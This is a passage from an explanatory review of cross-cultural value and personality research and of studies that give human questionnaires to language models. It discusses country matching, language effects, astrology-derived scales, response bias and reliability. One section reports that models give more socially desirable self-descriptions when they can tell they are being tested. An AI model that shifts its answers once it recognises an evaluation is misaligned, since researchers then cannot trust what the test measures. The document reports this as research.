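The average also hides some very large differences. Countries differed most in how justifiable people found sexual and other personal conduct, such as homosexuality and abortion. On a scale from 1 to 10, the median was 1.14 in Pakistan and 7.14 in the Netherlands. The most dissimilar pair of countries overlapped by just 6%. The next largest differences were in attitudes to violence, including domestic violence. The median was 1, the lowest possible score, in 28 countries, but 4.67 in Rwanda.

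Two countries can have a low overlap and still be on the same side of an issue. The distributions for trust in science in India and Libya overlapped by only 42%, yet average trust was above the midpoint of the scale in both countries, as it was in the other 58. Neither the overlap nor the standardised difference shows this, so Hanel, Maio and Manstead also report the difference between medians as a percentage of the whole scale. This difference is 37% for India and Libya, and 67% for the largest gap on sexual and personal conduct.

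Of the 41,821 comparisons between groups of all kinds, only 274 combined an overlap below 50% with a median difference of more than half the scale, and all 274 were between countries. Groups that differed in income, education, age or sex overlapped by 96–97% on average, and religious denominations by about 90%. Country predicts what someone thinks better than any of these other divisions, but still only weakly.

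### Measurement error and change over time

The small shares of variation found between countries may be underestimates, because random measurement error widens the spread of scores within a country but hardly moves the national average. *Differences in work values* (2014) reports that about 85% of the variation in work values lies within countries, but notes that measurement error inflates this figure.

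How much measurement error lowers the country share depends on the questionnaire. Suppose the variance is 12 between countries and 88 within them, giving a country share of 12%. If 35 of the 88 is error, the real variance within countries is 53 and the share rises to 12 / (12 + 53), or about 18%. For country to explain half of the real variation, 76 of the 88 would have to be error, and few researchers would use a questionnaire with that much error. Published shares are therefore probably somewhat too low, but error of this kind is unlikely to reverse the conclusion that people differ more within countries than between them.

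Errors that affect a whole country have the opposite effect. If a translator makes one item sound harsher in Korean, the Korean average moves, and a difference in wording looks like a difference in personality. Kajonius and Mac Giolla note that cross-country studies of personality often lack solid measurement invariance, and that the share could be even smaller than 1.8% if the measures worked the same way everywhere.

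The share of variation in values that lies between countries may also change over time. Greenfield (2013), in *Sociodemographic Differences Within Countries Produce Variable Cultural Values*, argues that values adapt to conditions such as wealth, schooling and city life. Nearly every country has built cities, schools and communication networks, which should make countries more alike. Meanwhile, inequality has grown within countries, and individualism encourages people to differ from their neighbours. Greenfield therefore doubts that Fischer and Schwartz would have found the same result a few decades earlier.

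Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analyzed World Values Survey responses from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 items, they calculated how widely the national averages were spread at each point in time. The averages moved apart on 27 items, while differences within countries showed no general trend. On most items, then, differences between countries seem to have grown relative to differences within them, which is the opposite of what Greenfield suspected.

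The largest changes were in attitudes to personal freedom. In Australia, the proportion of people who considered obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% in the first survey there to 18% in the latest, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. The spread of national averages on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141%, which multiplies the variance between countries by almost six. If country had explained 5% of the variation on such an item at the start, it would explain about 23% at the end, assuming that people within each country differed as much as before. For some attitudes, an estimate from one decade of the share that country explains can therefore be badly out of date.

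### What a national average represents

The small shares also led Schwartz to reconsider what culture is. In the article Greenfield was replying to, Schwartz accepts that his findings challenge the usual view of culture as a system of meanings that most members of a society share. He instead treats culture as a set of expectations and pressures outside the individual. A society's institutions express this culture, and its members' average values reflect it only indirectly. On this view, two countries can have distinct cultures even if country explains only 5% of the variation in their citizens' values.

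Greenfield would rather stop treating the country as the standard unit, because people may share more values with foreigners of similar wealth and education than with many of their compatriots. The World Values Survey's income groups are a poor test of this claim. The survey measures income relative to other people in the same country, so a well-off Rwandan and a well-off Swede may fall into the same group despite living in very different conditions. The higher overlap between income groups (96%) than between countries (84%) is therefore only weak evidence against the claim.

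A national average does not describe a typical citizen. Someone who knows that a person is Dutch can make a reasonable guess about that person's attitude to homosexuality but knows almost nothing about how extraverted they are.

### Matching a language model to a country

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) compared a model's answers with national results from the World Values Survey. On an item about not wanting homosexual neighbours, the model was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands. Attitudes to homosexuality are a better basis for such a comparison than extraversion, because countries really do differ in them. But one item cannot show that a model has a Russian or Vietnamese outlook, and a country outside the comparison could be closer to the model.

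When national averages are nearly the same, a match between a language model's score and one country's average can mean little, as an invented example shows. Four countries have average extraversion scores between 29 and 31.5 on a scale from 10 to 50, and the standard deviation within each is 7. Country explains about 1.6% of the variation, which is similar to the real figure for personality. A language model scores 30.4 on average, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning shifts that score with a standard deviation of 2 points.

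| Invented country | National average | Distance from the model's average | How often it is closest when the prompt changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29.0 | 1.4 | 33% |
| B | 30.0 | 0.4 | 14% |
| C | 30.5 | 0.1 | 15% |
| D | 31.5 | 1.1 | 38% |

A researcher who used only the model's average would report that the model resembles country C. But with a randomly chosen prompt, C would be closest only 15% of the time. A and D are closest more often because they are at the low and high ends of the range, so every very low score is closest to A and every very high score is closest to D.

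Removing the effect of the prompt would not make the match much more informative. Suppose a person from one of these countries scored 30.4, and all four countries were equally likely beforehand. With bell-shaped distributions, the probability that they came from C would rise from 25% to about 25.2%. Every score also has a closest country, however unusual the score is. A model that scored 48 would be closest to D, even though it would be 16.5 points above D's average and more extraverted than nearly everyone there.

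Real national averages can be just as close together. In Kajonius and Mac Giolla's data, ten of the 22 countries, including France, Malaysia, South Africa and the United Kingdom, have average extraversion scores within about a tenth of a standard deviation of one another. If a model scored in that range, a slight change of wording could change which country's average it was closest to.

The problem persists on attitudes that separate countries well. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) placed four models and 40 countries on a two-dimensional map. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to self-expression, which includes tolerance and gender equality. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre. The models estimated how people would answer ten questions from the World Values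 Survey, first for "a population of adults" and then for each country by name.

GPT-5.5's answers for the unnamed population were 0.073 units from its own answers for Argentina, 0.074 from those for Uruguay and 0.102 from those for the United States. But when GPT-5.5 described a named country, its answers were on average 0.193 units from that country's surveyed position, so this ranking is almost no evidence of which real population GPT-5.5 resembles. The task also asked the model to describe a population, not to give its own opinions. Naming a country moved the models' answers by 0.39 to 0.55 units on average, at least about as far as the typical country is from the centre of the map.

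The survey's date can also change the result. When Daryani and colleagues named a country but no year, the models' answers often fitted an older survey better than the latest one. The average lag ranged from 4.5 years for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 7.0 years for Claude Opus 4.8. A researcher who compares a model only with the latest national averages could therefore match it to the wrong country, even if it describes an earlier period quite accurately.

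Matching on many traits at once is easier to defend. If two countries differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each of 16 unrelated traits, their overall profiles are 0.3 × √16 = 1.2 standard deviations apart. Traits are often related, which reduces the gain. A model that tends to agree with every item may also shift on many traits together. More traits help only if the errors in a model's scores do not accumulate along with the real differences.

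A researcher who wants to name a closest country should at least report how certain the match is. The bootstrap is a suitable method, and Daryani and colleagues use it to compare models. They drew 40 countries at random from their list, allowing repeats, recalculated each model's average error, and did this 2,000 times. Gemini was closer to the surveys than Claude by 0.024 units, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.007 to 0.055, so they did not treat Gemini as more accurate.

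To test whether a model is closest to a particular country, the researcher could resample the survey respondents, the model's runs and a set of equivalent prompts, and report how often each country is closest. Readers also need an uncertainty interval for the gap between the closest country and the runner-up, and the model's distance from the closest country in within-country standard deviations. Resampling cannot correct for a survey whose respondents don't represent the country, so repeating the comparison with a second survey would be useful. If several countries remain plausible, the researcher should name all of them or leave out the national label.

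## Experiments on dimensions with disputed or no human signal

Researchers have also run experiments with language models on dimensions that are disputed or poorly supported in people. Psychologists disagree about whether East Asians and Westerners differ in analytic and holistic thinking, and about whether the usual tests of it measure a single trait. One team had GPT-4 write a personality test from an astrology textbook, and its scales had poor internal consistency. In both cases a model still produced orderly results, but it is hard to say what those results reflect.

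### Analytic and holistic thinking in people

In *The Geography of Thought*, the psychologist Richard Nisbett argued that Westerners tend to pay attention to separate objects, and East Asians to how objects fit into their surroundings. In one common task, people see three words, such as "seagull", "sky" and "dog", and choose which two go together. An analytic thinker would pair the seagull with the dog because both are animals, while a holistic thinker would pair it with the sky, where seagulls fly. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found East Asians prefer relational pairs, such as seagull and sky, more strongly than Americans do. Psychologists often connect thinking style with social orientation, which is how far people see themselves as independent or as part of a group.

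*Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences* (Na et al., 2010) used ten measures of social orientation and ten of thinking style. Average scores differed between cultures, roughly as the theory predicts. Within each culture, however, the measures of thinking style were almost unrelated to one another, and so were the measures of social orientation. A person who gave a holistic answer on one task was hardly more likely than anyone else to give one on another.

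These two findings are compatible. Small differences on many unrelated tasks add up, as in the earlier example of two countries compared on 16 traits, so a total over ten tasks can separate two groups quite well. But within a group, one task score does not help to predict another. "Holistic" would then describe the group's averages and not a trait that its members have more or less of. A model's answer to the seagull question would predict its answers on the other tasks just as poorly.

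Unreliable tasks could explain part of the result:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one task × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and both tasks have a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation will be only 0.15. Wong, Wyer and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Holistic Thinking*, suggest instead that holistic thinking is several different things: reacting to a scene as a whole, thinking about an object in relation to its background, and thinking about objects in relation to each other. When they used an exercise to encourage one of these styles, performance changed only on tasks that needed that style. The exercises also removed the differences between Indian, Hong Kong Chinese, North American and British participants, which suggests that the differences came more from habit than from ability. *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set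 of independent manifests*, a validation study of six instruments, also supports several separate tendencies rather than one dimension.

Later research has also cast doubt on the differences between countries. In *Investigating the geography of thought across 11 countries*, Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2024) tested 993 university students using a preregistered design, with plans recorded in advance. The three tasks involved finding a simple shape hidden in a complex one, or recognising either a large figure or the small figures that formed it. Response times differed between countries, but not in the way the theory predicts. The Filipino students closely resembled the Slovak ones, according to the University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026).

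This is a limited test of the East–West claim because Taiwan was the only East Asian participant and the United States did not take part. With about 90 students per country, chance alone would typically move the difference between two countries by about 0.15 standard deviations. Tasks of this type can also be unreliable. In the study by Hedge and colleagues described earlier, students' advantage for large letters over small ones had a retest reliability of zero.

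Other evidence supports a difference. *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* (Setionago, 2026) combines 139 studies with 23,629 participants in 28 countries. All the studies used a questionnaire about how far people see themselves as contradictory and changeable. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong had the highest scores, although most participants were students and many countries contributed only a few studies. National scores were unrelated to collectivism, the tendency to put the group first.

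The human signal therefore depends on the test. East Asians seem to describe themselves differently, but it is doubtful whether they find hidden shapes differently, and there is little evidence that one trait underlies all the tasks.

### The same model in Chinese and English

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) tested whether a language model answers differently in Chinese than in English. They gave seven measures to GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Each model answered every measure 100 times in each language, in a new conversation each time.

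Four of the measures concerned social orientation. In three, the model rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" (quoted in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*). In the fourth, it chose between pairs of circles whose degree of overlap represented a person's relationship with family, friends or colleagues.

*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes the three measures of thinking style. The model judged whether people's behaviour resulted from their personality or their situation. It assessed arguments that were logically valid but had absurd conclusions, for example that all things made of plants are healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, and therefore cigarettes are healthy. It also estimated how likely things were to change, such as the chance that two kindergarteners who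 fight will one day be lovers.

When prompted in Chinese, both models chose circles with more overlap, explained behaviour more by the situation, rejected more of the absurd conclusions and expected more change than in English. When GPT had to recommend an insurance slogan, it leaned towards one about the customer's family in Chinese and one about the customer's own peace of mind in English. If the English prompt told the model it was an average person born and living in China, its answers moved towards those it gave in Chinese.

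Lu and Zhang told Dolan that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards", but those standards come from studies of people and do not apply well to repeated runs of one model. Hu and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which newer models rated how often they would ideally like to feel various emotions. Ratings for calm emotions averaged 4.93 out of 5 in English and 4.72 in Chinese. This 0.21-point gap counts as large, at 0.92 standard deviations, only because the scores varied so little from run to run.

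### Attempts to repeat the result

In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) object that two models and 4 to 12 items per task are too few for a general claim. They tested eight models, four American and four Chinese, with 30 to 60 items per experiment. Lu and colleagues had not released their items or prompts, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones based on the same psychological literature.

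| Experiment | Answer scale | Average difference, Chinese minus English | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a situation improve? | 0 to 1 | 0.005 | DeepSeek and Qwen, higher in Chinese |
| What causes someone's behaviour? | 1 to 7 | 0.023 | Qwen, higher in Chinese; GPT and ERNIE, lower |
| Is a conclusion acceptable? | yes or no | 0.000 | None |
| How will a relationship develop? | 1 to 7 | −0.004 | GPT, higher in Chinese; Kimi, lower |

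The average differences between the two languages are tiny. In the first experiment, adding a sentence saying that people often grow and change raised the ratings by 0.165, about thirty times the effect of changing the language. In a small extra test with the overlapping circles, only ERNIE chose differently in the two languages.

But the averages hide effects in some individual models. Sun and Wang found seven significant results across eight models and four experiments, whereas chance would produce one or two at the usual 5% level. The largest was Qwen's shift of 0.57 points when it judged the causes of behaviour. GPT and ERNIE shifted the other way on the same task, so the three effects partly cancelled out. These results suggest that language affects some models, but not consistently across models.

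Sun and Wang's instructions may also have suppressed the effect they were looking for. Their sample prompt told models not to assume anything about a person's cultural background, and to give a neutral rating if the scenario lacked detail. A model that follows these instructions has little opportunity to show a cultural default. According to their summary of the design, models in the experiment on the causes of behaviour had to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a very similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so this instruction could have removed the difference between languages. The first experiment also replaced statements about loyalty to a group with questions about whether a situation would improve, which concern a different attribute.

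Sun and Wang sent their criticism to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study. They say the journal rejected it because it did not clarify the study or challenge its conclusions enough. Lu and Zhang told Dolan that readers should be cautious about generalising to other models or versions. Sun and Wang give good reason for that caution, but they tested newer versions of GPT and ERNIE with different items, so they cannot show that the older versions did not behave as reported.

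Hu and colleagues' experiment shows even more clearly how averages can mislead. They tested GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 on the seagull task and others, with 100 runs per model in each language. Averaged over both models, the score for relational pairs was 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, and they reported no significant effect of language. But ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The averages imply that GPT-4o scored about 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English, so the two models shifted by about one and a half points each in opposite directions.

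Each model's fit with the theory also varied by task. When rating the causes of an employee's lateness, ERNIE blamed the individual more in English than in Chinese, as the theory predicts, although its word-pair results contradicted the theory. GPT-4o fit the theory on word pairs but showed no significant difference between the two languages on lateness.

A model may answer similarly in two languages even when their speakers clearly differ. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) compared how people and models interpret demonstratives (words such as "this" and "that"). In a condition that required taking another person's perspective, 86.0% of Chinese speakers chose one interpretation, compared with 62.5% of English speakers. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered much the same in both languages. Across four conditions, it chose a given kind of answer 64%, 58%, 40% and 38% of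 the time in English, and 68%, 62%, 40% and 44% in Chinese. A difference between human groups is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's answers to differ between their languages.

Language also changes scores on traits that are much better established in people. In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, GPT-4 played 829 invented people and answered a short Eysenck personality questionnaire in six languages. On the extraversion scale, which runs from 0 to 6, the simulated people averaged 2.21 in Spanish and 3.25 in Turkish. The real Spanish sample on which the simulation was modelled averaged 4.56, far above the simulated average in every language.

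The differences were larger on psychoticism, Eysenck's name for a mixture of coldness and disregard for rules. The same invented people averaged 0.39 in Hebrew and 2.11 in Slovak, about 2.4 standard deviations apart. The population surveys described earlier show that countries rarely differ by nearly that much in personality. Since only the language had changed, the translation or GPT-4's handling of it is a more plausible cause than national character. Such effects can also change a model's scores on traits that are well established in people, so a language effect on a disputed trait is not surprising.

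### What a language effect might mean

A model that seems more holistic in Chinese may be repeating how books and articles describe East Asians, as holistic and collectivist, whether or not that description is accurate. This would explain why telling a model in English to answer as a Chinese person also makes its answers more holistic. But that result shows only that a model can adopt the role when asked, not that a Chinese prompt without the instruction has the same effect.

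The model may instead be reacting to wording. Two translations of a statement can differ in force, and languages differ in which part of a scene a sentence mentions first. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows that such differences can affect scores even when no model wrote the text. When professionals translated human-written English photo captions into Japanese, the balance between captions scored as holistic and as analytic shifted by 13.21% on average. The Japanese translations scored as less holistic, the opposite of the cultural stereotype, so the scoring was sensitive to sentence structure as well as to what the captions described.

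The model may also have a real tendency of its own to attend more to context when using Chinese, across many kinds of task. It could have learned this from text without merely repeating claims about Chinese people, as a child can pick up a local habit without hearing anyone describe it. Such a tendency should appear in tasks that have little in common, persist when the wording changes, and affect what the model does outside questionnaires.

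Varying the language and the cultural cue independently can help separate these explanations. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT-4o rated how depressed a friend was. The ratings were slightly higher in English than in Chinese (68.2 against 66.7), but they were also higher for a Chinese friend living in China than for an English-speaking friend in the United States (68.6 against 66.3). If a Chinese prompt only acted as a cue for China, the two effects should have gone in the same direction. The comparison is imperfect because a model may rate a Chinese friend differently without answering from a Chinese point of view.

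A fuller test would also need several translations of every task. Suppose a model scores 0.4 points higher in Chinese on a collectivism scale, and equally good versions of the scale within one language produce scores with a standard deviation of 0.3. With one version in each language, the difference has a standard error of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42, so a gap of 0.4 could easily come from the choice of translation. Running each version 100 times would not reduce this error. With ten versions in each language, the standard error falls to about 0.13, so wording alone would be unlikely to explain a gap of 0.4.

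Researchers could test whether a model repeats a reputation by choosing a case in which the reputation and the data disagree. Americans are often thought to be less collectivist than the Japanese, but Wong and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies in which Americans scored higher on collectivism. Researchers could ask a model in English to answer as an average person from Japan and then as one from the United States. If the model gave the Japanese person the higher score, it would be following the reputation and not the survey results. Translation could not be the cause, because the prompts would differ only in the name of the country. The researchers could then remove the country and compare the model's answers in Japanese and English over several translations. A language effect that matched the reputation would suggest repetition, while one that appeared only in some translations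 would suggest that the wording was the cause.

A real tendency would have to show up in the same direction on many tasks. The results so far count against one in GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, because both models changed in the predicted way on some tasks but not on others. Na and colleagues found inconsistency among individuals within a culture, but the cultures' averages mostly differed in the predicted direction. Comparing a model's 100 answers in Chinese with its 100 in English also compares averages, so it is fair to expect similar consistency from the model.

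The evidence fits a mixture of repetition and wording better than a general holistic tendency, and the mixture probably varies between models. The insurance slogans still matter, because a company that uses the model may want to know if Chinese and English speakers receive different advice, whatever psychologists decide about holistic thinking. A researcher can report that difference without making a claim about cognitive style.

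### A personality test from an astrology textbook

In August 2026, Rotem Monsa and colleagues published a study, led from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, that included scales with no scientific basis. Feng (2026) reports in *AI可测试性格，并预测人类反应* that the researchers used GPT-4 to write two personality questionnaires. For one, they gave it excerpts from the DSM-5, the standard manual for diagnosing mental disorders, and it wrote items about traits such as suspicion of other people's motives. For the other, they gave it an astrology textbook that assigns character traits to the signs of the zodiac. The researchers gave 600 people both questionnaires and an established Big Five test.

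The DSM-5 items correlated as expected. For example, avoidant and dependent traits tended to occur in the same people, as they usually do. The astrology scales were less coherent. Monsa told reporters that the traits of Aries, Leo and Sagittarius, which astrologers group as fire signs with similar characters, did not go together in real people. Answers to both questionnaires still predicted depression, anxiety and well-being about as well as the Big Five test did. GPT-4 also predicted people's average answers and the correlations between items with high accuracy for both questionnaires, before anyone had filled them in.

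A scale can predict well-being without measuring one trait. Suppose an invented fire scale has three items: "I make friends easily", "I rarely stay angry" and "I like trying new things". Each correlates 0.3 with well-being, and none correlates with the others. The correlation between their total and well-being is then:

(0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) / √3 = 0.52

If the three items correlated 0.5 with one another, the total would be a better measure of a single trait, but its correlation with well-being would fall to 0.9 / √6, or about 0.37. The unrelated items predict better because each contributes different information. This doesn't support astrology, because the items describe ordinary sociability, temper and curiosity, and they would predict well-being equally well if the textbook had assigned them to a different sign.

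The accurate forecasts of average answers are compatible with incoherent scales for a different reason. GPT-4 can forecast an average from how widely people agree with a statement, without any information about which people differ from one another or which statements belong together. For example, nearly everyone agrees that they care about their friends, and few people say that they enjoy frightening strangers.

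Forecasting the correlations is harder because it requires knowing which characteristics occur in the same people. If GPT-4's forecasts for the astrology items were accurate, it must have predicted that many items from the same sign would be only weakly related, even though it could write the scale from a textbook. So the ability to write convincing items for a trait is not evidence that the trait exists, in people or in the model.

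The forecasts also suggest a simple reason why a model's own questionnaire answers may look human. A model that can predict the typical answer to each item can also give that answer when asked about its own personality. Its average would then match the human average on an astrology scale as easily as on an extraversion scale.

### An empty scale as a control

Researchers testing models could include an empty scale, which has an invented name and items that do not measure a single trait in people. If a panel of models produces the same pattern on the empty scale as on a real one, the pattern is not evidence for the real trait.

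A fire-sign scale can serve as a control for an apparent cultural effect. Suppose a panel's scores on a holistic thinking scale rise by 0.40 points when the language changes from English to Chinese. If its scores on a fire-sign scale with the same answer format also rise, by 0.35 points, most of the increase probably comes from something general, such as a response bias or stronger wording in Chinese. Only the remaining 0.05 points could be specific to holistic thinking, and that difference would need its own margin of error.

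The two scales should match in length, in the number of reverse-keyed items and in how desirable the answers are. Otherwise a model that favors desirable answers could score differently on them for reasons unrelated to either trait. The same translators should work on both scales.

The astrology questionnaire would not be an ideal control as it stands, because its items individually predict well-being even though they do not form a trait. Changing the source text may not solve this problem. GPT-4 invented personality traits even from a Bosch oven manual, according to TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions*. Items about being careful or warm would still describe real differences between people.

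A better control would regroup the items of existing tests at random. With 100 items from ten scales, a researcher could form 1,000 random sets of ten, each with the same number of reverse-keyed items as the scale of interest, and calculate the language effect for every set. If the holistic thinking scale showed a larger effect than 990 of the sets, the effect would be unusual for a set of personality items. If it showed a larger effect than only 700, there would be little reason to attribute the effect to holistic thinking. The same procedure works for differences between models, the stability of scores over repeated runs and the match with a particular country.

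An astrology scale is more useful than random sets for checking whether a model repeats what it has read, because nobody has written about the random sets, while many texts claim that Leos are proud, generous and fond of attention. If a model answered as if these traits went together, even though they do not in people, that would be fairly direct evidence that it had learned a description rather than a pattern of human behaviour.

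The same scale could help researchers interpret the effects of cultural instructions. A researcher could tell a model in English that it is an average person born under Leo and measure how much its score on the Leo scale rises. The researcher could then tell the model to answer as an average person born in China and measure the rise on a collectivism scale. If the score on the Leo scale rises as much, the rise in collectivism cannot count as evidence about Chinese people, because a description with no basis in fact has an equally large effect.

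## Human questionnaires given to many models

Most of the experiments above compared a model with itself in another language. In 2026, four teams gave human questionnaires to groups of models. Much of the apparent disagreement among their results arises because they tested different models and reported percentages of different quantities. Zierahn and colleagues found that 244 models hardly differed in personality, while Shao and colleagues found that nine models differed on almost every dimension. Meyer and colleagues concluded that most of the differences between their 56 models had nothing to do with personality. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki and colleagues traced nearly half of the variation in 45 questionnaire scores to a single component.

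### Models that describe themselves favourably

Zierahn and colleagues first checked whether the statements in five Big Five questionnaires make sense for a language model. The original statements did not meet their standard, but statements adapted for models could. The researchers then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families (sets of related models, such as the different sizes of Llama). With the adapted wording, poor results are harder to attribute to statements that describe a human life.

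The 3% share between models and the merging of four dimensions, mentioned earlier, come from this adapted questionnaire. The merged dimensions correlated at 0.92 or more, so one score predicts about 85% or more of the variance in another, and four separate scores add little information beyond a single score. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* had already reported that the five human factors did not appear in models' answers.

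Training may explain part of the merging. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Tuning moved the scores towards socially desirable traits. In a panel with both kinds, the tuned models will tend to score as more agreeable, more conscientious and calmer, so those traits will correlate across the panel even if nothing else connects them.

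Shao and colleagues saw the same tendency when they compared their nine models with 603,322 people who had answered the same 50 Big Five items. The models generally scored higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect, and their scores varied less than people's did. The models' scores overlapped most with people's on extraversion.

Models may give more favourable answers when they can tell that they are taking a personality test. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked*, the researcher Aadesh Salecha described giving a model 100 questions one at a time, in batches of 20, or all together, and wiping its memory between batches. The model's answers moved towards the desirable end of each trait once it saw 20 questions together, and Salecha's colleague Johannes Eichstaedt said that the models "catch on".

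Sending each item separately should make the test harder to recognise, and Meyer, Shao, Plisiecki and their colleagues all did so in their main experiments. But Shao's prompt named the questionnaire, and Plisiecki's mentioned a "psychometric questionnaire" in its first line, so the models in those two studies did not have to work out that they were being tested.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far answers can move in this direction. Nine models played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles. Each model answered 60 statements for each person twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The size of the effect was:

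effect = average shift in score / standard deviation of the shifts

On ordinary rating scales, the effects were consistently large. But this measure increases when the changes are more uniform, as well as when they are larger. If the scores of all 50 invented people rose by about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect would be 5, even though a rise of 0.5 might be modest.

Okada and colleagues then paired statements from different traits and asked which one described the person better. The statements in each pair were almost equally desirable, at most 0.18 points apart on a nine-point scale, so choosing either one did little to make a better impression. This format reduced the shift substantially, and the scores still largely recovered the intended profiles. The experiment shows how far models' answers shift when they are told to make a good impression, which may be further than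 they shift without that instruction.

### Telling a trait from a response bias

A model that describes itself favourably is at least reacting to what the items say. Meyer and colleagues looked for a cruder problem, response bias. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared the results with the answers of 20,993 people. They assumed that each answer follows this equation:

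answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait and b is the response bias. The value of k is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one.

Take a fairly calm respondent with a neuroticism level of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, who also tends to agree with things, so that b is 0.5. The average answer to ordinary items such as "I worry about things" will be 3 + (2 − 3) + 0.5 = 2.5. For reverse-keyed items such as "I keep my cool", it will be 3 − (2 − 3) + 0.5 = 4.5. A researcher who sees only these two averages can work backwards:

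θ = 3 + (2.5 − 4.5) / 2 = 2

b = (2.5 + 4.5) / 2 − 3 = 0.5

The same two averages reveal what makes respondents differ from one another. If they differ mainly in neuroticism, those who agree more with the worry items will agree less with the calm ones, and the averages will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in response bias, those who agree more with the worry items will also agree more with the calm ones, and the correlation will be positive. With enough items for the random error to average out, the correlation is:

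ρ = (variance of b − variance of θ) / (variance of b + variance of θ)

Rearranging this gives the share of the variation between respondents that comes from response bias:

bias share = variance of b / (variance of b + variance of θ) = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people, which gives a bias share of (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9%. In models, the correlation was +0.68, which gives (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84%. Across all five traits, the bias share was 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models.

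With only 56 models, these figures are approximate. The 95% interval for the neuroticism correlation runs from 0.51 to 0.80, which corresponds to a bias share of about 76% to 90%. Leaving out the five models that gave the same answer to every item lowers the range across traits to about 78–87%. Even at the low end of the interval, or without those five models, the bias share is still far from the human figures.

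Some models agreed too readily and others disagreed too readily, and each model's bias stayed in the same direction within a questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that the bias comes from a learned habit of pleasing the user, which should push all models towards agreement.

Their method cannot detect flattering self-descriptions. A model that presents itself as calmer than it is will reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool", as a calm person would, and the equation will count this as low neuroticism. A panel's bias share could be zero even if its models exaggerate their virtues to different degrees.

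### When reliability comes from the wording

Response bias distorts some scores much more than others. If r is the proportion of reverse-keyed items in a scale, the average score after the usual reversal is:

score = θ + (1 − 2r) × b

When half of the items are reverse-keyed, the bias cancels out. The neuroticism scale that Meyer and colleagues used has 33 ordinary items and 27 reverse-keyed ones, so a bias of one full point moves the score by only 0.1. The same bias lowers the score by 0.6 on the unbalanced emotional stability scale of the 50-item test, and it moves the score by the full point on a scale with no reverse-keyed items. A balanced questionnaire can therefore give a fair average score even for a strongly biased model.

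An unbalanced questionnaire can also make a panel of biased models appear to have a coherent trait. Meyer and colleagues tested this with 29 instruments: the five Big Five scales and 24 measures of willingness to take risks, which included both questionnaires and choices between gambles. For each instrument, they compared the average correlation between items with the proportion of reverse-keyed items. Across instruments, these two figures correlated at −0.95 in models, so the balance of the items almost completely determined how reliable an instrument seemed. In people, the correlation was −0.41.

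On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average. Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of agreement between items, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which most researchers would accept as good evidence of a single trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero.

A ten-item scale shows why. If models differ only in response bias, and any two ordinary items correlate at 0.6, then a scale of ten ordinary items has an average correlation of 0.6. If five of the items are reverse-keyed, reversing their scores flips the sign of their correlations with the other five. The 20 pairs with the same keying still correlate at 0.6, but the 25 pairs with opposite keying correlate at −0.6, so the average is (20 × 0.6 − 25 × 0.6) / 45, or about −0.07.

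Replacing self-descriptions with choices did not remove the problem. In a gambling task, the equivalent of a reverse-keyed item is a choice in which the risky option is A instead of B. A model that prefers B looks risk-seeking when B is always the risky option and inconsistent when the researcher mixes the positions. On one such task, alpha fell to −0.52. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in all ten versions of the procedure they tried, including one that showed the model its earlier items and one that reversed the order of the options.

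A researcher could even make a model appear to have a desired personality by choosing which items to use. Meyer and colleagues scored every model once on only the ordinary items and once on only the reverse-keyed items. On their index of bias, the average person scored 0.09 and the models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. Proprietary models, available only through their developers' services, averaged 0.23, and open models, which anyone can download, averaged 0.48.

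Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the items while keeping the wording the same, an easy remedy that nobody had yet tested. This should help with a model that tends to choose 5 regardless of what the number means, but not with one that tends to agree, because that model would still choose "accurate" when the label moved to the other end of the scale.

### Why the bias share can be high

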